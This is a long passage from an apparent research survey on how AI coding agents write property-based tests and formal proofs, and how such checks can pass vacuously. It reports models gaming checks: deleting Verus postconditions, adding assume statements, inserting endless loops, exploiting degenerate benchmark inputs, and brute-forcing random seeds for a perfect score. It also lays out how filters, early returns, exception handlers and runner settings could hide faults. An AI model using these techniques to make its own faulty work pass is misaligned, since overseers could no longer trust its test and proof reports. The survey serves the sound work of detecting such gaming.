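When the prompt required Hypothesis and asked for tests of everything in the documentation, recall ranged from 42.1% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 83.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Opus 4.8, which the researchers added later, reached 81.2%. Its recall was only 39.3% with an open prompt that asked for a failing test and did not mention property-based testing. It usually stopped after exposing one bug, even though a note at the end of the prompt asked it to cover as many issues as possible. It found at least one bug in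 97% of the problems but all the bugs in only 12%.

A third prompt kept the requirement to use Hypothesis and the goal of covering the documentation, but dropped the advice on which properties to write. Opus 4.8 did as well with this prompt as with the full version. It could evidently test thoroughly without that advice, but did so only when the main instruction called for it.

The researchers also classified 160 misses under the full prompt. In 31% of them, the test generated the triggering inputs but then discarded them. In another 31%, the generator's range did not suit the bug. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, tested text made of letters, numbers, punctuation, symbols and spaces, so it never drew the control characters that triggered the bug. In another problem, its range was too wide. It drew cache expiry times from all integers, so the few seconds around the boundary almost never came up.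 Following Hypothesis' advice to use the most general generator makes it possible to find such a bug, but adding a second generator that concentrates on the documented boundaries would make finding it likely.

Two bugs went undetected in at least two of three runs for every combination of model and prompt. One is in a library for two-way dictionaries. If a program updates one two-way dictionary with another, the new contents replace the old ones instead of being added to them. About 70% of generated inputs trigger the bug once a test makes that call, but agents rarely thought to pass a two-way dictionary. The other bug appears only when a configuration file splits one table into at least three pieces with other tables in between, which random generation seldom produces.

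Jing and colleagues mistakenly describe 200 inputs per test as the Hypothesis default; the documented default is 100. Their experiments did use 200, because the prompts told agents to set that number. If one input in a hundred triggers a bug, 200 independent draws have an 87% chance of finding it, compared with 63% for 100 draws, so the same tests would probably find fewer bugs at the real default.

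PBT-Bench scores agents on exposing bugs, so it measures skill rather than gaming, and a narrow generator lowers an agent's score. The results show that capable models often write generators that miss bugs by accident, so a narrow generator alone is weak evidence of cheating. The results can't show how often an agent would narrow a generator on purpose if it were scored on passing. The recall figures also don't carry over to ordinary bugs, because the researchers dropped problems that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM 5.1 both solved completely.

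Jing and colleagues looked for cheating on the benchmark itself. They ran Sonnet 4.6 with a prompt that encouraged cheating and found no hardcoded assertions or similar tricks in 30 runs. However, an early version of their setup sometimes left backup copies of the library files where agents could read them, and agents did so in 8.0% of 4,800 runs. The researchers repeated the affected runs and found no detectable effect on recall.

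### Agents that tune generators

The closest report of agents gaming generators comes from Keles (2026), in *Ephyra*. Ephyra is a testing library for Rust in which coding agents write the input generators. The user supplies a rule for what counts as a valid input and some measures of variety, which for web addresses include the address's length and whether it contains a query. The agents then repeatedly revise the generator to score better on those measures and to reach more of the program's code.

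Keles calls reward hacking a crucial problem because an agent can improve the score without making the test better at finding bugs. He gives no cases or rates. For instance, an agent could add the same query to every address, which would raise the score but add almost no variety. The method still helped find 349 bugs in 14 systems.

These agents had an incentive to score well on a generator, not to hide faults in their own code. So there is still no documented case of an agent narrowing a generator to get its own faulty program past a property, though it could happen.

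### Shortcuts that fit the test inputs

Agents have exploited narrow inputs that someone else chose. In *Omokage*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models to rewrite 30 numerical programs to run fast on Nvidia GPUs. The grader used a differential check, comparing each program's output with a reference on secret scoring inputs. It also measured speed against a bound, an estimate of the fastest the hardware could run the original algorithm. In an early round, the inputs for two programs made shortcuts unusually effective.

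The first program, floyd-warshall, finds the shortest distance between every pair of points in a network. The researchers drew the connection lengths evenly from 0 to about 256, which gave each point about 25 connections of length zero. Those connections were enough to link the whole network, so every correct answer was 0, and a program that returned only zeros would have passed. Four models exploited this and reached 24 to 78 times the bound.

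The second program, ludcmp, solves systems of linear equations by LU decomposition, which splits a matrix into two triangular ones. In every test matrix, the diagonal entry of each row outweighed all the other entries in that row combined. Five models switched to Jacobi iteration, which improves a guess step by step, and reached up to 54 times the bound. Jacobi iteration works well on matrices like these but slows down or fails on others.

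Zhang and colleagues recorded both cases as reward hacking and changed the inputs. They now require inputs to resemble real use and not to guarantee that a shortcut wins. They switched floyd-warshall to measured delays between computers on the Internet and ludcmp to a general matrix. When they ran all the agents again, only one solution to either problem beat the bound, and it did so by using less precise arithmetic for part of the work.

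The ludcmp verdict is debatable, because the agents' task description specified what kind of matrix to expect. A programmer who knew this could reasonably choose Jacobi iteration. Zhang and colleagues also accepted 18 solutions that scaled numbers to suit the promised input range of −1 to 1. The case against the floyd-warshall solutions is stronger, because a program that finds shortest distances only when they are all zero has no practical use.

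Keeping the inputs secret did not prevent either shortcut, because the secret inputs had the same special property. Hidden lists without repeated values would also fail to expose the faulty quicksort.

Other solutions passed only because the grader had tried too few sizes. Zhang and colleagues had a language model look for bugs on inputs that the task allowed but the grader had not used, and a separate agent ran the code and reproduced 56 of the 77 suspected bugs. The researchers failed 28 solutions that had passed, half for wrong output and half for errors such as crashes and hangs. One stopped before finishing a grid of 2,000 by 1,501, and another crashed when a dimension was 1. These look like ordinary mistakes, and 19 of the 28 came from open-weight models, which were also weaker at programming in the study.

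## How can a property pass without testing anything?

A precondition can hide a bug even when the generator produces the inputs that trigger it. A property-based test with a precondition checks a statement of the form "if the input meets the precondition, the output satisfies the property", which is true whenever the input fails the precondition. For example, "if a list has no repeats, quicksort keeps all its elements" is true of the faulty quicksort on every list, because the function sorts lists without repeats correctly and all other lists fail the precondition. A pass is vacuous when it carries no information because the test never tried anything relevant.

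In Hypothesis, one added line is enough. This version draws lists of five numbers from ten values:

```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers(0, 9), min_size=5, max_size=5))
def test_quicksort(items):
    assume(len(set(items)) == len(items))    # discard lists with repeats
    result = quicksort(items)
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(result, result[1:]))
    assert Counter(result) == Counter(items)
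```

Both properties are intact and the generator still produces repeats, but `assume()` makes Hypothesis discard every list on which the code fails. Users can also attach such a condition to the generator with `.filter()`.

Many preconditions are legitimate, and Jing and colleagues found that models write bad ones even when they gain nothing by it. An agent could add a precondition to get its own faulty code past a test, but this has not been observed.

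### Discard limits

Filtering can be detected from the number of draws, because the runner has to replace each discarded input. With uniform draws, the filter discards about 70% of the lists, so 100 accepted tests take about 331 draws.

Most tools stop after discarding too many inputs. In an example from ScalaTest, a testing library for Scala, a run of 100 tests may discard up to 400 inputs. The Rust version of QuickCheck stops if 10,000 tries yield fewer than 100 valid tests. Hypothesis used to stop after ten times as many tries as the requested number of tests, or 1,000 tries by default. In January 2026, Hypothesis (2026) relaxed this rule to tolerate conditions that few inputs meet. It now stops only at 99% confidence that fewer than 1% of inputs would pass the filter.

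All of these limits leave room for a filter that removes exactly the inputs on which a program fails. If those inputs make up a share p of all draws, the filter discards p/(1 − p) inputs for each accepted one. A limit of L discards per accepted test therefore stops the run, on average, only if

p > L/(L + 1).

| Tool | When it gives up | Share of inputs a filter can remove |
|---|---|---|
| ScalaTest, in its example | Over 400 discards for 100 tests | Up to 80% |
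| QuickCheck, original version | 1,000 tries for 100 tests | Up to 90% |
| Hypothesis, before January 2026 | 1,000 tries for 100 tests | Up to 90% |
| QuickCheck for Rust | 10,000 tries for 100 tests | Up to 99% |
| Hypothesis, since January 2026 | 99% confident that under 1% qualify | About 99% |

The filter in the quicksort test removes 70% of inputs and stays within every limit in the table. Rarer bugs are even easier to hide. With 1,000 possible values instead of ten, the filter removes only 1% of inputs.

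Hypothesis' *Health checks* describes a separate warning, `filter_too_much`, for tests that reject too many inputs. The filter might not trigger this warning either. If values were drawn uniformly, it would discard about 23 lists before accepting its tenth, and 50 or more in fewer than 1% of runs, so a check with a threshold of 50 would rarely trigger. Hypothesis repeats values more often than uniform draws would, so the warning could appear more often in practice, but users can also turn it off.

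An agent can't make a property pass by discarding every input. According to Hypothesis (2016), a test that contains `assume(False)` fails with an error because the tool can't find enough valid inputs.

Filters can also disable inputs that a programmer wrote into the test by hand. Suppose someone adds [0, 0] with an `@example` line after the first failure, and an agent later adds the filter. The line stays in the file, but Hypothesis discards [0, 0] without checking it. In the mailing-list thread *Should assume() filter explicit examples?* (Wolneykien, 2022), a user pointed out that the code looks as if all such examples pass. A maintainer replied that the behavior was "a little odd" but deliberate, because it supports tests that combine several sources of inputs.

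### Passes that leave no record

An early return removes the same inputs without producing any discards:

```python
    if len(set(items)) < len(items):
        return
```

Hypothesis counts a test function as passing if it ends without an error. In a run of 100 lists, about 70 now never reach quicksort, but the runner still reports 100 passing tests.

The early return also makes the test less likely to catch unrelated bugs. Suppose quicksort has a second bug that one in a hundred repeat-free lists triggers. With `assume()`, the runner keeps drawing until it has tested 100 such lists, and it catches the second bug 63% of the time. With the early return, it tests only about 30, and the chance falls to about 26%. If an agent put the return on the first line, all 100 tests would pass without running quicksort, whereas `assume(False)` would cause an error.

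Some tools make it easy to count an untested case as a pass because they have two ways to write "if A then B". In ScalaTest, the operator `==>` discards a case when its left side is false. A programmer could instead write the logically equivalent "not A, or B", which is true when A is false, so the tool counts a pass. In the Rust version of QuickCheck, a property can report a discard only if it returns a special test result instead of true or false.

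A test can also run the code and then ignore the failure:

```python
    try:
        assert Counter(quicksort(items)) == Counter(items)
    except Exception:
        pass
```

Python raises an exception when an assertion fails, and this code catches it, so the test passes on every list, including [0, 0]. The bug-hunting agent that Maaz and colleagues studied wrote such a test, apparently by accident.

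A property also passes without testing anything when its assertions are inside a branch or loop that never runs. A loop that compares each element with the next makes no comparisons if quicksort returns an empty list, so the test passes. GenProg, the 2012 repair program, passed its sorting check the same way, with an empty list.

### Vacuous proofs

Researchers have documented vacuous passes best in formal verification, which uses proofs instead of sample inputs. A programmer writes a specification, which consists of preconditions on a function's input and postconditions on its output. A program called a verifier then checks a proof that the code meets the postconditions for every input that meets the preconditions. Dafny and Lean are languages with verifiers of this kind, and Verus is a verifier for Rust.

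In formal verification, the statement to prove has the same if-then form as a property-based test. If the preconditions contradict each other, for instance by requiring a list to be both empty and nonempty, no input satisfies them, so the verifier accepts any code.

A contradiction can also be in the description of a system, where it is harder to see. *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) translated specifications from TLA+, a language for describing distributed systems, into Verus and had language model agents prove properties of them. One specification described how a group of computers elects a leader. The agents had to prove Agreement, the property that no two computers lead in the same election term.

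The agent first claimed that Agreement was false and listed ten steps that led to two leaders. A second agent reviewed the work and found that the first step was impossible in any group of three or more computers, because it required the set of messages to equal two different sets at once. The first agent then proved Agreement, but the proof showed that a similar conflict prevented any computer in a group of two or more from becoming a candidate. Agreement held in those groups only because they could never elect a leader.

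The proof is valid, and nobody cheated here. The specification also stated that some computer eventually becomes leader, and that property fails in every run with three or more computers. Checking it would have shown that Agreement held vacuously. The equivalent check for the quicksort test is that some of the tested lists contain a repeated value.

### Added assumptions

Verifiers also let programmers declare a fact without proving it. In Verus, the statement `assume(P)` makes the verifier treat P as true from that point on. This has legitimate uses, such as stating facts about hardware or about libraries outside the verified code. But anything follows from a false statement, so a proof that contains `assume(false)` can establish any postcondition. Strelbytska and colleagues note that Verus then reports zero errors, even though the proof only assumes that the program is correct.

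Models do exploit this. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes VeruSyn, a pipeline that uses language models to write millions of Verus programs with proofs and then trains a smaller model on them. Its developers found that models, particularly small ones, often cheated the verifier, and they give three examples:

- One model deleted the keyword that marks postconditions. Verus then read the claims that the model had to prove as preconditions, which it could take for granted. Changing the specification was the most common form of cheating.
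- Another model had to prove that a function correctly reports whether every number in a list is below a threshold. It copied that conclusion into an `assume` statement just before the function returned true.
- In a function that computes running maximums, a model put an endless loop before the line that returns the result. Verus accepted every claim about the result because the program could never reach that line.

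The third trick is a vacuous pass in the strict sense, because the verifier checked only that the result is right if the function returns. Verus now requires evidence that every loop ends.

The VeruSyn paper also reports that without a filter for cheats, a model trained on such proofs cheats more and more. VeruSyn's filter compares each function's specification before and after the model's work and looks for added assumptions.

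An added assumption is not always a cheat. In *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026) had Claude verify a doubly linked list, in which each element points to both of its neighbors. Over four phases, the number of `assume` statements fell from 75 to 11. Claude could not remove the last 11, which all concerned connecting the chain of pointers to the abstract list it represents. The final result was 45 verified items and no errors, but it still relied on those 11 assumptions. Antoneac and colleagues disclosed them, but a grader that checked only for errors would have treated the proof as complete.

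### How researchers detect vacuous proofs

The simplest safeguard is to prevent the model from editing the specification and to search its answer for forbidden statements. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) does both. It gives a model a formal specification and asks for code and a proof. The model fills in marked gaps, and a script inserts its text into the original file, so the model can't replace a postcondition with "true", which any program satisfies. Another script rejects `assume(false)` and `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

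They also worried that a model might open a comment in one gap and close it in the next to comment out the specification between them, but no model did. They then read five randomly chosen successes for each language and data source and found no cheating beyond what the scripts had caught.

The same review also found that about 9% of the specifications behind successful solutions were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language. Searching for forbidden statements would not catch these, because the model had proved the specification it was given without cheating. Bursuc and colleagues point out that these are still valid tasks, though not the ones they had intended.

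Strelbytska and colleagues use a similar pair of checks. The first requires the problem statement in the finished file to be identical to the one in the original. The second rejects any assumption that was not in the original, even if the agent has hidden it behind a new name or inside a macro (a shorthand that expands into other code).

They also submitted each problem to Verus with an empty proof. If Verus accepted it, they removed the problem as trivial or vacuous.

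| Translation method | Translations tested | Trivial or vacuous |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary program | 6,070 | 145 (2.4%) |
| Language model agent | 13,608 | 1,235 (9.1%) |

The two rates are not directly comparable, because the agent translated many specifications that the program could not handle. Both are also imperfect measures of vacuity, because the test counts some meaningful statements as trivial when Verus can prove them without help, and it misses vacuous statements that need a real proof. It missed Agreement, for example, because the proof required the agent to find a suitable invariant, a fact that stays true at every step.

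Strelbytska and colleagues also checked the 40 problems in their final benchmark for invented preconditions. The assumptions in each translation had to match those in the source, because an extra one would make the statement easier to prove. They say it is still difficult to decide which additions are fair, because some TLA+ properties hold only under assumptions that the specification leaves out.

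Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EXVERUS*, found the same fault in Dafny2Verus, an existing dataset of Dafny programs translated into Verus. They were looking for problems to test a tool that repairs Verus proofs. Many of the dataset's problems had tautological preconditions and postconditions, which are true whatever the program does. Yang and colleagues interpret these as signs of reward hacking.

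A tautological precondition is harmless because it excludes no inputs, but a tautological postcondition lets any result pass. To remove such problems, Yang and colleagues asked a language model five times, with slightly different prompts, whether each specification made the program trivial. They took the majority vote and kept 67 problems. Repeating the question reduces random errors, but the model can still miss the same kind of tautology every time.

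### Where proof and random testing differ

In Verus, `assume(false)` makes a proof succeed, but in Hypothesis, `assume(False)` makes the test fail because the runner needs actual inputs and finds none. A contradictory precondition is therefore a serious danger in a proof but easy to notice in a random test. The main danger in random testing is a filter that rejects only some inputs, because the test still has plenty left to run.

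With a partial precondition, passing random tests also establishes less than a proof does. If a verifier accepts quicksort for lists without repeats, the function is correct on every such list, whereas a hundred random tests with the same precondition show only that it worked on those hundred lists. Verus also makes verified callers prove that they meet a function's precondition, so verification would expose the restriction as soon as one of them tried to sort a list with repeats. A precondition in a Python test does not restrict the code that calls quicksort.

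Verus's safeguards only partly carry over to Hypothesis tests. Verus has a short list of statements that introduce unproven facts, and a script can search for them. A script could find `assume()` in a Hypothesis test just as easily, but an early return or an exception handler is ordinary Python with many legitimate uses. Unlike Verus proofs, random tests are executed, so a test runner could count how many inputs reached the assertion and how many of those contained a repeat.

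## When does a property say too little about the code?

A test can generate every kind of valid input, discard none of them, and still pass the faulty quicksort because its property is too weak. If the test checks only that the output is sorted, it won't detect that the quicksort drops duplicates, even after a million lists.

### Which programs satisfy a property?

It helps to think of a property as the set of programs that satisfy it. With pre as the precondition, the set for a property P is

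S(P) = {f : for every x, pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x))}.

Only correct programs satisfy a complete specification. Checking two properties together rules out any program that fails either one. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies "the output is sorted", and a function that returns its input unchanged satisfies "the output has the same elements as the input". Only correct sorting functions satisfy both, because any collection of integers has exactly one ascending order.

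The table shows which of four programs satisfy each rule on every list of integers.

| Rule | Correct sort | Faulty quicksort | Always returns [] | Returns its input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two runs give the same output | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Output matches a copy of the faulty code | No | Yes | No | No |
| Output is sorted | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Same values as the input, ignoring repeats | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
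| Same elements as the input, counting repeats | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Sorted, and same elements counting repeats | Yes | No | No | No |

*Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) includes a prompt that describes which properties a bug-hunting agent should look for. One of its examples is the rule that ignores repeats, `set(sort(x)) == set(x)`. A test that combined this rule with a check that the output is sorted would look complete, but the faulty quicksort would pass it.

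A course assignment at Brown University asks students to write an oracle for sorting and notes that an oracle's test cases are themselves programs. Students need correct sorters that the oracle should accept and broken ones that it should reject. Mutation scores, which a later section explains, turn this idea into a number. F# for Fun and Profit's *Choosing properties in practice, part 1* looks for weaknesses in a property by imagining an "Enterprise Developer From Hell" who tries to trick the tests into passing, which is a useful exercise for anyone scoring an agent.

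### Tautologies and mirrored code

A tautology is true of every program, so testing it cannot reveal wrong output. For example, `assert quicksort(items) == quicksort(items)` can fail only if the code crashes, because quicksort always gives the same output for the same list. Comparing two runs is useful when something could make them differ. For instance, Naziri and colleagues describe tests of two engines that run language models. The tests check that an engine's response to one request does not depend on the other requests it is handling.

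A mirroring property computes the expected answer with the candidate's own method. Hughes explains in *How to Specify it!* why programmers are tempted to write one. An example test for a function that reverses lists can state that [1, 2, 3] becomes [3, 2, 1]. A random list has no prewritten answer, so the obvious step is to write a second function that predicts it. That function is no easier to write than the first, and the programmer is likely to repeat the same mistakes.

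If an agent copies the faulty quicksort into the test and compares the two versions, both return [0] for [0, 0] and the test passes. Unlike a tautology, this test will fail once someone fixes the quicksort.

Very simple functions are hard to test without copying their code. ploeh blog (2016) discusses a function that returns a player's opponent in a tennis game. A test that lists the right answer for each player would just repeat the code, but a tester can instead check that no player is their own opponent. With only two players, that rule excludes every wrong answer.

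Recomputing the answer can be useful if the agent works from the documentation instead of copying the code. When Naziri and colleagues tested cronie, a program that runs jobs on a schedule, their agent wrote a 92-line Python model of the rules in cronie's manual. Under those rules, `*/2` in the day-of-week field means every second day starting on Sunday, so the job should not run on Monday. cronie listed a run at midnight on Monday, so the test failed. A test that copied cronie's own calculation would have passed. An agent can still misread a manual the same way in both the code and the test, and the same problem can arise when it writes the reference for a differential check.

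### Properties that are true but weak

Many useful properties are weak because they check only one aspect of the result. For example, decoding an encoded text should return the original, but an encoder and decoder that both return their input unchanged pass that test on every text. An encoder and decoder that share a wrong character table would also pass, although no other program could read the encoded text. A tester can rule out both pairs by also checking that the encoder turns a known text into its published encoding.

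How much the weakness matters depends on which wrong programs are likely. Jing and colleagues left core encoding and decoding functions out of PBT-Bench because round-trip tests would catch bugs in them too easily. An accidental bug usually affects only one of the two functions, so the round trip fails. An agent that writes both functions to earn a pass could in principle satisfy the property without encoding anything.

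Maaz and colleagues' agent used a weak property to find a real bug. A function in a toolkit for Amazon's cloud service was supposed to split a dictionary into chunks of a given size, but it returned the first chunk repeatedly. The agent's property required merging the chunks to restore the original dictionary, and the test failed on a dictionary with two entries. A function that ignored the chunk size and returned the whole dictionary as one chunk would satisfy the same property.

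### What agents put in their own tests

Most research on agent-written tests covers example tests, so it applies only indirectly to properties. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied the tests that agents wrote for their own use while working on 500 real bugs from SWE-bench. They used a program to sort 8,796 assertions from five models into four kinds.

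| Kind of assertion | Example | Share, depending on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The output equals an expected value | 51.5–59.7% |
| Property | A dictionary contains a certain key | 17.1–22.5% |
| Sanity | The result is not empty or missing | 14.9–19.8% |
| Relational | A score lies between 0 and 1, or the code raises a certain error | 3.5–9.2% |

Chen and colleagues use "property" to mean a loose check on a single result, not a rule tested on many generated inputs. The test files contained 44,196 statements that print a value, about five for every assertion. These statements help catch a mistake only if the agent reads the printed value and recognizes that it is wrong.

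These agents gained nothing by writing lenient tests, because the benchmark's own tests decided whether they had fixed the bug. Writing more tests did not clearly help them either. When a revised prompt asked GPT-5.2 to write test files, it did so in 95.6% of tasks, up from 2.4%, but it solved 359 of the 500 tasks both times.

Even an exact assertion is only as reliable as its expected value. Jing and colleagues sampled bugs that models missed when the prompt did not mention property-based testing. The test's expected value was wrong in 59% of these cases. In another 32%, the test tried a few hand-picked inputs that did not trigger the bug.

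Comparisons with human testers are inconclusive. Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Test Presence*, classified 85.4% of agents' assertions and 88.1% of people's as strong. But their tool could not interpret the plain `assert` statements that many Python projects use, and it found assertions in only 7% of the human-written files. They acknowledge that this invalidates a direct comparison. Their definition of "strong" also does not depend on whether an assertion is correct or can fail. It includes any equality check, even one that compares a function's result with itself.

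Agents may also rely too much on mocks. A mock is a stand-in for a real component, such as a database, that returns prepared answers during a test. Mocks make tests faster and more predictable, but if the real component behaves differently from the mock, a test can pass while the program fails in use. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) includes an example from MLflow, a machine learning tool, in which the test replaces an evaluation function with a mock and then checks only that the code called it once.

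Hora and Robbes examined changes to tests in public software projects during 2025. Agents added mocks in 36% of their changes, compared with 26% for other contributors. Some of that difference reflects the projects agents work on. In projects with at least 50 agent contributions, the median rates were 36% for agents and 28% for others, but the difference was negligible in projects with 10 to 49. Hora and Robbes counted mocks without judging whether each was justified, so their figures can't show how often mocks hid a bug.

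### Tests that lock in a fault

A regression test records what a program does now, so that developers notice if a later change breaks it. If the program is already wrong, the test can record the mistake as correct behavior. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, call a test fault-enforcing if it passes on the faulty code and fails on the corrected code. Such a test has the same effect as a mirroring property, although most fault-enforcing tests check specific examples rather than properties.

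To measure how often this happens, they took 145 past changes to three Python libraries and planted small faults in the changed functions. They kept only faults that the library's own tests missed and that at least one model-written test could expose. Claude Haiku 4.5 then received the earlier code, the faulty new code and the diff between them, but never saw the correct new code. It wrote a test for the changed lines and had up to six rounds to make the test pass.

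| What the generated test did | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Enforced the fault | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passed on both versions | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Failed on both versions | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Existing tools of this kind keep only the tests that pass on the current code, so they would discard every test that revealed a fault. Among the remaining tests, the share that enforce a fault would rise to 11% for Qiskit, 21% for SciPy and 29% for pandas.

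In one SciPy case, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so a normal call raised an error. The generated test passed only if the call raised an error. This pattern was common among fault-enforcing tests, 37% to 57% of which required an error, compared with 3% to 9% of fault-revealing tests.

Charoosaei and colleagues also followed the fault-enforcing tests through up to 49 later changes to each library. Between 83% and 91% of the tests still enforced their fault at the end. At some point during those changes, the library's own tests would have caught 36% of these faults in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

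Planted faults may differ from the mistakes programmers make, and one small model wrote all the tests. A stronger model might notice more faults, but requiring it to revise a test until the current code passes would still favor tests that accept those faults.

The same thing could happen with a property. An agent that reads only the faulty quicksort might infer that the function should return each distinct value once. The faulty quicksort would satisfy that rule on every random list, but a correct sort would violate it whenever a list contained duplicates.

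### Properties from documentation

Documentation gives the agent a separate account of what the code should do. If the quicksort's documentation says it returns all the elements in ascending order, the agent can derive a property that the faulty code violates. A test derived from the code alone can't catch a mistake that the agent takes for intended behavior.

Maaz and colleagues told their agent to test only properties with explicit support in the code's documentation, its comments or the way other code uses it. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, examined 933 modules in 100 Python packages and wrote 984 bug reports. Maaz and colleagues reviewed 50 reports and judged 56% valid (95% confidence interval 42% to 70%). They considered 32% both valid and worth reporting to the maintainers. The sample came from the 80% of reports that a model had scored highest, so the rate for all 984 is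 probably lower. With a revised scoring method, 18 of the 21 top-rated reports were valid.

One of these bugs was in NumPy, a widely used numerical library. Its `wald` function draws random numbers from a distribution that has only positive values. According to the Hypothesis developers, the agent used this mathematical fact and the documentation, which says both parameters must be positive, to test whether the results were positive too. Rounding errors sometimes made them negative. An agent that treated the function's output as correct would have had no reason to report the negative values. NumPy's maintainers confirmed the bug and accepted a fix.

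The 56% figure is the share of the agent's bug reports that were correct. It leaves out bugs that the agent's tests missed, because a weak property lets a bug through without producing a report.

Naziri and colleagues later ran the same agent on ten larger programs, using Claude Opus 5. They estimate that 78% of its tests checked a property stated in documentation, and 14% checked one stated in code. These labels are uncertain, because language models assigned them and two models agreed on the source in only 75% of a sample. Of the 180 bugs they reported, 24 were crashes, uncaught errors or hangs. The other 156 were wrong results, which a test would miss if it checked only that the program kept running. Maintainers have confirmed 65 new bugs so far and rejected three reports.

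Documentation helps less when it is incomplete. For the two engines that run language models, only 56% of the properties were stated in documentation, while 38% were stated in code. Some documented rules are also hard to check because the program's output doesn't show whether the program followed them. cronie's manual explains which lines in a file are settings and which are jobs, but cronie does not report how it read each line. The agent got around this using cronie's limit of 1,000 settings. It wrote 1,000 settings followed by the line it wanted to test, so cronie would report an error only if it read that line as another setting.

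Agents can also misunderstand what a function is meant to do. In python-dateutil, a package for working with dates, the agent assumed that the computed date of Easter must always be a Sunday. But the package can calculate Easter under an older calendar, and the date it returns might not fall on a Sunday in the modern calendar. The maintainers said this was intended, though confusing.

The test in the agent's Easter report also has a more basic fault. It wraps its assertions in a block that ignores errors, so it passes no matter what date the function returns. The agent must have found its supposed counterexample some other way, perhaps with an earlier version of the test. A reviewer who checked only whether the property was reasonable could have missed this fault.

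None of these studies rewarded an agent for getting its own faulty code past a property, so they can't show how often an agent would weaken a property on purpose. The closest evidence comes from formal verification, where models working on Verus proofs changed the specification to get their proofs accepted. An agent that could edit a Hypothesis test could weaken the test's properties in the same way. If it could also edit the documentation, it could rewrite the description of quicksort to say that the function removes duplicates.

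## What can go wrong through the runner, the seed and the shrinker?

Even with a strong property and a good generator, a test catches a bug only if the runner tries enough inputs and reports the failures it finds. If an agent can alter the runner's settings, it can make a faulty program more likely to pass without changing the property or the generator. If the agent's code runs in the same process as the tests, it can also change the reported result.

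### Settings that weaken the search

The table lists the main Hypothesis settings that affect how thoroughly Hypothesis searches for failing inputs. All have legitimate uses. An agent could change any of them to make its own faulty code pass a property test, but there is no documented case of this.

| Setting | Default | Honest reason to change it | Cost in detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 100 | Each test is slow | Rare bugs usually escape |
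| Time limit per input | 200 milliseconds, or none on test servers | Some machines are slower | Very slow code passes |
| Phases | All | A quick run needs only known inputs | Without the generating phase, the runner tries nothing new |
| Health checks | On | The user has judged a warning harmless | Signs of a weak test disappear |
| Seed | New each run, but fixed on test servers | Repeated runs should agree | A bug missed once stays missed |
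| Stored failures | Kept in a local folder, but off on test servers | Runs should not depend on old files | The runner has to find a known bug again |

If one input in a hundred triggers a bug, cutting a test from 100 inputs to ten lowers the chance of catching it from 63% to about 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰). The faulty program's average reward rises from 0.37 to 0.90. Common bugs are much harder to hide this way. About 70% of five-element lists drawn from ten values contain a repeat, so ten such lists miss the faulty quicksort's bug only about six times in a million.

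Honest programmers also trade detection for speed. *Notes on Hypothesis performance tuning* (2015) suggests cutting the number of inputs from the default, then 200, to as few as 50 for tests that use Django, a web framework, because Hypothesis has to set up and roll back a test database for each input. If each input has a 1% chance of triggering a bug, that change lowers the chance of detecting it from 87% to 39%.

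The change can be made outside the test file. Hypothesis' *Configuring test settings* shows how to define a "fast" profile of ten inputs for a whole test suite. With pytest, the usual program for running Python tests, a profile normally goes in `conftest.py`, which pytest loads before the tests. Two lines there can weaken every test that doesn't set its own number of inputs, and a reviewer who reads only the tests won't see them.

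Hypothesis rejects a setting of zero inputs, but an error message in its source code points users to the phases setting for turning off generation. If only the "explicit" phase remains, the runner tries just the inputs that programmers wrote into `@example` lines. The faulty quicksort then passes unless one of those lists contains a repeated element.

Most health checks warn about slow or wasteful tests, but one warns about fixtures that run once per test function instead of once per input. A fixture is code that prepares something a test needs, such as an empty database. If it runs only once, all 100 inputs share the same database, and data left by one input can change the result for the next. According to the Hypothesis documentation, turning off this check may make a test unsound.

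Another check warns about oversized inputs. Hypothesis limits how many random choices can go into an input. If an input exceeds the limit, Hypothesis doesn't count it and generates a replacement. The test will therefore miss any bug that appears only on larger inputs, and if the warning is off, the user may not learn that Hypothesis is discarding those inputs.

### Fixed seeds

A random number generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. Fixing the seed therefore turns a property-based test into a fixed list of examples. Hypothesis can compute the seed from the test function, so the inputs stay the same until someone changes that function or upgrades Hypothesis or Python.

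Developers fix the seed so that a test doesn't fail for reasons unrelated to their latest change. The Hypothesis documentation suggests quick runs with a fixed seed after every change and longer random runs overnight. If one input in a hundred triggers a bug, a run of 100 inputs has a 37% chance of missing it. Ten runs with fresh seeds reduce that chance to about four in 100,000, but ten runs with the same seed leave it at 37% because they repeat the same inputs.

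An agent could also search for a seed that makes the test pass, since Hypothesis accepts one on the command line. A program with this bug passes on 37% of seeds, so the search would take fewer than three tries on average. If Hypothesis computes the seed from the test function, the agent could change the seed by making a small edit to that function. Neither trick would get the faulty quicksort past a test on 100 lists of five digits, because practically every seed produces at least one list with a repeated digit.

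An agent could also fit its code to the test inputs. Hypothesis has a verbose mode that prints every input, so the agent could record them and store the right answers for those on which its code fails. It would need to store about 70 answers for the faulty quicksort, but typically only one or two for a bug that one input in a hundred triggers.

Agents have exploited predictable seeds on another kind of task. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to write a program that repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. The test took its seed from a visible command-line setting. One agent hardcoded the seed as 42. Another tried about 200,000 seeds until one reproduced the data from the first round. With the seed, the program could reconstruct the payoffs and pick the best option every time, which raised its score from about 0.4 to a perfect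 1.0.

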